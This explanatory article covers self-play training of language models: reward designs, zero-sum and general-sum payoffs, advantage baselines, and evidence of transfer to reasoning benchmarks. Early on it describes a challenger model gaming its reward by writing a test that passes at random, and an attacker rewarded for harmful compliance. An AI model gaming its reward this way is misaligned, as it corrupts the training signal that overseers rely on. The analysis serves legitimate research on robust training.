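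A bug that fails basic checks earns a reward of −1. The checks confirm, among other things, that the tests pass on the original code and that some fail once the bug is introduced, so every valid bug has at least one known repair.

The formula seems to favour bugs that are almost impossible to fix. But with eight attempts, a very hard bug will usually defeat all of them and earn −0.8. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the expected reward is

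$$1 - 1.8\,p - 1.8\,(1-p)^8$$

which is highest at $p = 1 - 8^{-1/7} \approx 0.26$. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2. With 64 attempts it would fall to about 0.06, because even a very hard bug would then usually yield at least one success.

The challenger can exploit this reward too if it writes the tests, by including one that passes at random with the ideal probability. It then earns the highest expected reward whatever the solver does, and the solver has nothing to learn. Wei and colleagues call this a dominant strategy, and show that requiring tests to give the same result every time doesn't remove it, because the result can depend on the solver's code in a way that looks random. A less capable challenger can do something similar with a single source of difficulty, for example by setting only multiplication problems and lengthening the numbers whenever the solver improves.

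They conclude that developers shouldn't let this kind of self-play run until the challenger has fully exploited its reward, as they would in chess or Go. They recommend basing the tasks on a large variety of real code and keeping the challenger close to its original instructions. Yu and colleagues have some evidence for the first of these two recommendations. R-Zero raised Qwen3-8B's average score on nine reasoning benchmarks from 49.9 to 53.7. Yu and colleagues kept the same challenger reward but added about 11,600 human-written examples and a new way of selecting questions for the solver, which raised the score to 56.7.

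The challenger's reward may matter less in practice than in this theory. Self-play improved Wei and colleagues' model by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. But when they ignored the solver's success rate and rewarded the challenger only for passing the checks, the results were almost as good. They suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy for the challenger to learn from.

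### Zero-sum and general-sum payoffs compared

The table compares the opponent's zero-sum and general-sum rewards. In the first three rows, the defender scores 1 for deflecting a harmful request and 0 otherwise, and the general-sum attacker receives 1 if the defender complies. In the other rows, the solver's score is the fraction of its eight attempts that succeed, and the general-sum challenger receives $r(s)$.

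| Outcome | Zero-sum opponent | General-sum opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Defender deflects the harmful request | −1 | 0 |
| Defender complies with it | 0 | 1 |
| Defender writes gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| Solver succeeds in all eight attempts | −1 | −0.8 |
| Solver succeeds in four | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Solver succeeds in one | −0.125 | 0.775 |
| Solver succeeds in none | 0 | −0.8 |

A zero-sum reward gives the attacker as much for gibberish as for a harmful answer, and it gives the challenger the most when all of the solver's attempts fail. Under the general-sum reward, the challenger and the solver both score higher when one attempt succeeds than when none does. Both therefore benefit from solvable tasks, but the minimax theorem no longer guarantees the solver's score at equilibrium.

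## How can one model learn from both sides of a zero-sum game?

Self-play often uses a single model for both roles, so the opponent improves along with the learner. Sharing a model creates a difficulty in a zero-sum game, because the model loses in one role whatever it gains in the other.

### The average reward is always zero

Let $J(\theta, \theta')$ be the first player's expected reward when a model with weights $\theta$ moves first and one with weights $\theta'$ moves second. The second player's expected reward is $-J(\theta, \theta')$. If the same weights control both seats, the model's average reward is

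$$\tfrac12 \big[ J(\theta, \theta) - J(\theta, \theta) \big] = 0$$

A perfect player and one that moves at random both average zero, so training can't use this average as its objective. Instead, as Li and colleagues explain, the update treats each seat in turn as the learner and takes the opponent's moves from a frozen copy of the model. It then adds the two gradients:

$$g = \nabla_\theta \big[ J(\theta, \bar\theta) - J(\bar\theta, \theta) \big] \quad \text{at } \bar\theta = \theta$$

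Suppose each player chooses a strong or a weak move, strong beats weak, and equal moves draw. If the learner plays the strong move with probability $s$ and the frozen copy with probability $\bar s$, the learner's expected reward is $s(1 - \bar s) - (1 - s)\bar s = s - \bar s$ in either seat. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal, but its slope in $s$ is 1. Both halves of the update therefore make the strong move more likely, even though the average reward stays at zero.

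In *SPIRAL*, the prompt specifies which player the model is. When a game ends with reward $R$ for the first player, the update weights the first player's moves by $R$ and the second player's by $-R$. Following this gradient can still make the policy cycle through strategies without converging, as it does in games with cyclic preferences.

We also can't tell from the model's results against itself whether it is improving. During training, the model won 51 to 52 per cent of games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier, while its win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 12.5 to 67.4 per cent.

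### When one output plays both roles

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares their rewards. An output's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) ask a model to read a payoff matrix and write a mixed strategy for each player. A trainer might score this output twice, with reward $r$ as the row player and $-r$ as the column player. Nie and colleagues prove that the model learns nothing from these rewards if both go into the same GRPO group.

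With $G$ outputs, the group contains the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and $-r_1, \dots, -r_G$. Their mean is exactly zero, and their standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac1G \sum_k r_k^2}$. Output $y_k$ therefore has the advantages $r_k/\sigma$ and $-r_k/\sigma$. Both multiply the same gradient, so its contribution is

$$\Big( \frac{r_k}{\sigma} - \frac{r_k}{\sigma} \Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k) = 0$$

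If $\sigma$ is zero, every reward is zero and there is no gradient. The table shows an example with two outputs, where $\sigma = \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.447$.

| | Reward as row player | Advantage | Reward as column player | Advantage | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.6 | 1.34 | −0.6 | −1.34 | 0 |
| Output 2 | −0.2 | −0.45 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0 |

Putting the two roles in separate groups doesn't solve the problem by itself. The row rewards then have a mean of 0.2 and the column rewards a mean of −0.2, so the first output's advantages are +1 and −1. These still cancel because the same text receives two opposite rewards.

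The theorem doesn't cover turn-based games, where the players write different moves and each move gets only one of the two rewards. It also doesn't cover separate copies of the policy, or groups that normalise the two roles asymmetrically. It doesn't cover a KL penalty either, but the model learns nothing about the game from that penalty.

Nie and colleagues avoid the cancellation by giving each output a single reward for how close its two strategies are to equilibrium. If $A$ is the payoff matrix and $p$ and $q$ are the strategies, the reward is

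$$r = 1 - \frac{\max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (p^{\top} A)_j}{2(\max A - \min A)}$$

The numerator, called *exploitability*, is the duality gap for a pair of strategies. In the coin game from the first section, suppose the output has both players choose with even odds. Chooser could average 1 by deviating, and Hider could limit Chooser to 0.5, so the exploitability is 0.5 and the reward is 0.875. The equilibrium strategies get a reward of 1.

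This turns the game into a task for one player, and the trainer has to know every payoff to compute the reward. That is easy for a small matrix but not for a long conversation. Nie and colleagues trained a model on games with two or three actions per player and tested it on games with five. The model succeeded on a game if the best of its four attempts had an exploitability, scaled as in the formula, below 0.10. Training raised the success rate from 2 per cent to an average of 37 per cent across three runs, which ranged from 14 to 58 per cent. Fine-tuning on equilibria from a conventional solver gave 61 per cent.

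### When moving first looks like skill

In a preference game each player wins half the time on average, but many board and card games favour one seat. In *SPIRAL*, the first player's share of self-play wins rose from 42.7 per cent before training to 62.4 per cent at the end. With rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the same model finally averaged about +0.25 when moving first and −0.25 when moving second.

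To see the effect on training, suppose the first player wins 80 per cent of games. It uses two openings equally often, which win 85 and 75 per cent of the time. The second player has two defences, which win 25 and 15 per cent. The last two columns of the table give each choice's average advantage, which is its average reward minus a *baseline*, an estimate of the player's expected reward.

| | Average reward | With one baseline for both seats (0) | With a baseline for each seat (±0.6) |
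|---|---|---|---|
| First player, better opening | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| First player, worse opening | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Second player, better defence | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Second player, worse defence | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

Because the first player usually wins, a shared baseline usually gives the worse opening a positive advantage estimate and the better defence a negative one. If a batch contains only the worse opening, the update will probably make that opening more likely.

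These errors cancel over many games. The better opening still gets more credit than the worse one, so its probability rises and the other's falls, since the two must add up to 1. Like subtracting one half in the first section, subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the player's own moves leaves the expected update unchanged, and a good baseline only reduces the noise. Here, separate baselines lower the average squared advantage from 1 to 0.64. With the win rates at the end of *SPIRAL*, they would lower it only to 0.94, though those rates combine three games, and one of them may be more imbalanced.

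### A baseline for each seat

*Role-conditioned advantage estimation*, the method in *SPIRAL*, keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ for each game $G$ and seat $p$:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\, b_{G,p} + 0.05\, R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

The baseline already includes the latest reward when it is subtracted, so it depends on the player's moves. But substituting one equation into the other shows that the advantage is 0.95 times the advantage computed with the old baseline, so the only effect is a slightly shorter step.

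Without this baseline, training failed in a way the paper calls *thinking collapse*. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 200 steps, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent. With the baseline, it kept writing 1,300 to 1,500 characters. The failed run used no baseline, but one shared by both players would have averaged zero anyway.

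Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, found a less dramatic effect. Their method subtracts each seat's average return in the current batch from that seat's returns. When they averaged over both seats instead, a model trained on Kuhn Poker did much worse at Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game, with its normalised score falling from 63.9 to 35.7 as first player and from 62.1 to 21.5 as second player. But a model trained on Tic-Tac-Toe improved from 75.3 to 82.7 as first player in that game and from 27.7 to 49.9 as second player in Leduc Hold'em. Their starting model could already reason at length, which may have protected it from collapse.

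### Many games with few visits

A running average needs repeated play to become accurate. If it starts at zero and a seat's true average is 0.6, it reaches only about 0.14 after five games. This is a problem for Li and colleagues' method, GameSmith, because its training set has 336 variants of 29 games.

Their baseline, CRAB, combines two estimates:

$$b_i = \frac{K\, \bar y_{-i} + \kappa\, m}{K + \kappa}$$

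Here $\bar y_{-i}$ is the average reward in the $K$ other games in the batch with the same rules, size and seat. The prior $m$ is a linear model's prediction from those three features. The linear model learns from earlier batches, so it gives an estimate even for a variant that the language model has never played. The number $\kappa$ sets the weight of the prior.

Li and colleagues use $\kappa = 4$ and play each sampled variant five times, so $K$ is usually 4 and the two estimates count equally. If a player wins three of the other four games and loses one, its average is 0.5. With a prior of 0.1, the baseline is 0.3, so a win has an advantage of 0.7 and a loss has an advantage of −1.3.

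The best $\kappa$ is the variance of a single result divided by the prior's mean squared error. Li and colleagues estimated it at 6 to 7 by playing more games with two frozen checkpoints. At the later checkpoint, CRAB's mean squared error was 0.096, compared with 0.129 for the prior alone and 0.240 for the batch average alone. But even with a perfect baseline, the average squared advantage would be about 0.92, the variance of a single result. Replacing the batch average with CRAB therefore lowers it by only about 12 per cent, from 1.16 to 1.02. The test didn't include the running average.

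CRAB also subtracts half of an estimated value for the current position, so that a player gets less credit for winning from a strong position. In grid games the estimate comes from looking two moves ahead or, if that doesn't settle the result, from playing 16 random games to the end. The estimate doesn't depend on the move the player is about to make, so subtracting it doesn't change the expected update.

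### Early evidence of transfer

Researchers mostly train language models on these games to try to improve the models' reasoning on other tasks. An early example is SPAG, the method in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024). In its word game, Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it unwittingly. The defender wins by working out the word first, and the rewards are zero-sum.

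The models couldn't follow the rules reliably, so they first imitated games that GPT-4 had played against itself. They then went through three rounds of self-play, in which a frozen copy played both sides and the model trained on the winner's moves. Cheng and colleagues left out the losing moves because training on them was unstable. They also mixed in ordinary instruction data, so they needed a control that received this data without self-play. The table gives the geometric mean of eight benchmark scores.

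| | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| After imitating GPT-4 | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| Imitation, then instruction data | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.6 | 56.8 |

Self-play finished 1.4 and 1.0 points ahead of the control. After one round, it led by only 0.5 and 0.3 points, so some of the final difference may come from the extra training.

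### Self-play without a teacher

*SPIRAL* trains models through self-play, with no imitation stage first, on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and a negotiation game in which players trade resources. For comparison, other copies of each model learned to imitate 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

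| | Original model | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play did better than imitation for every model. With Qwen3-4B-Base, this advantage held across three random seeds, and doubling the number of games used for imitation didn't help.

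Only base models, which have had little or no training in answering questions, made large gains. The last two models in the table had already had such training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0, and self-play afterwards added 1.9 points. Much of the ten-point gain may therefore come from general habits that other kinds of training also teach, such as working through a problem before answering.

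A base model's score also depends heavily on how researchers test it, which makes gains over that score hard to interpret. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scores 73.4 per cent in *SPIRAL* but 63.2 per cent in the tests by Li and colleagues.

*SPIRAL* argues that games teach reusable ways of reasoning. GPT-4.1 labelled the model's reasoning and found case-by-case analysis in 72 per cent of its poker games and 71 per cent of its mathematics solutions late in training. This shows that the model uses the same approach in both, but not that it learned the approach from poker.

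### How much comes from the teacher?

Li and colleagues measure the effects of imitation and then of self-play. Qwen3-32B plays their 29 games against itself, and a smaller model learns from its reasoning and moves before training by self-play. One control learns from Qwen3-32B's play in the three games used by *SPIRAL*, and another learns from its solutions to logic, spatial and mathematics problems. All the imitation datasets have the same number of tokens. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks.

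| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.5 | 53.5 | 43.1 | 54.3 |
| Imitation, non-game problems | 60.8 | 67.2 | 53.7 | 61.8 |
| Imitation, three games | 60.6 | 68.4 | 42.7 | 62.7 |
| Imitation, 29 games | 62.5 | 70.3 | 47.9 | 65.1 |
| 29 games, then self-play with a running average | 62.7 | 72.0 | 47.3 | 64.9 |
| 29 games, then self-play with CRAB | 64.9 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 65.4 |

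Qwen3-4B-Base gains 19.4 points, 17.0 from imitation and 2.4 from self-play. Most of the imitation gain isn't specific to games, since training on non-game problems gives 15.3 points. For Mistral, non-game problems work much better than games. The imitation gain also depends on the teacher's written reasoning. When Li and colleagues deleted the reasoning and kept only the moves, Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 28.8, because the model learned to answer without reasoning first.

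The zero-sum reward applies only in the self-play stage, where CRAB adds 0.3 to 2.8 points. This comparison slightly favours self-play, because Li and colleagues report self-play results at a selected checkpoint but imitation results at the end of training. Still, Qwen3-4B-Base stayed above its starting score at every checkpoint they tested with CRAB, whereas it spent most of training below that score with the running average.

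A larger set of games also keeps the reward informative for longer. If every game in a group is a draw, the rewards don't show which moves were better. In self-play on the three games, draws rose to between 25 and 31 per cent of games by the end of training. With the larger set, draws stayed at about 15 per cent or less for all four models.

### Does the reward have to be zero-sum?

Whether skills learned from a win-or-lose reward transfer to other tasks also depends on the opponent. In *SPIRAL*, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.4 on the reasoning benchmarks after self-play on Kuhn Poker. It scored 33.4 after playing the same game against a fixed Gemini model and 29.6 against a fixed Mistral model, both below its original 34.0. Yuan and colleagues also found that fixed opponents led to overfitting. Their model trained against an expert poker player scored zero on every game except the one it had practised.

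None of these experiments changes only the reward while keeping the game and the learning opponent the same. The closest evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who also trained a model on a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which both players receive the same reward. The original model averaged 60.7 on seven reasoning benchmarks. Self-play raised this to 62.1 with Hanabi, 61.4 with Kuhn Poker and 63.5 with Tic-Tac-Toe. When the models worked in AutoGen, a system in which several models solve a problem together, Hanabi and Kuhn Poker training both raised the average from 79.1 to 81.5. The ranking of the three games is uncertain because one benchmark has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer there raises the average by almost half a point. Still, training with the cooperative reward seems to transfer about as well as training with the zero-sum ones.
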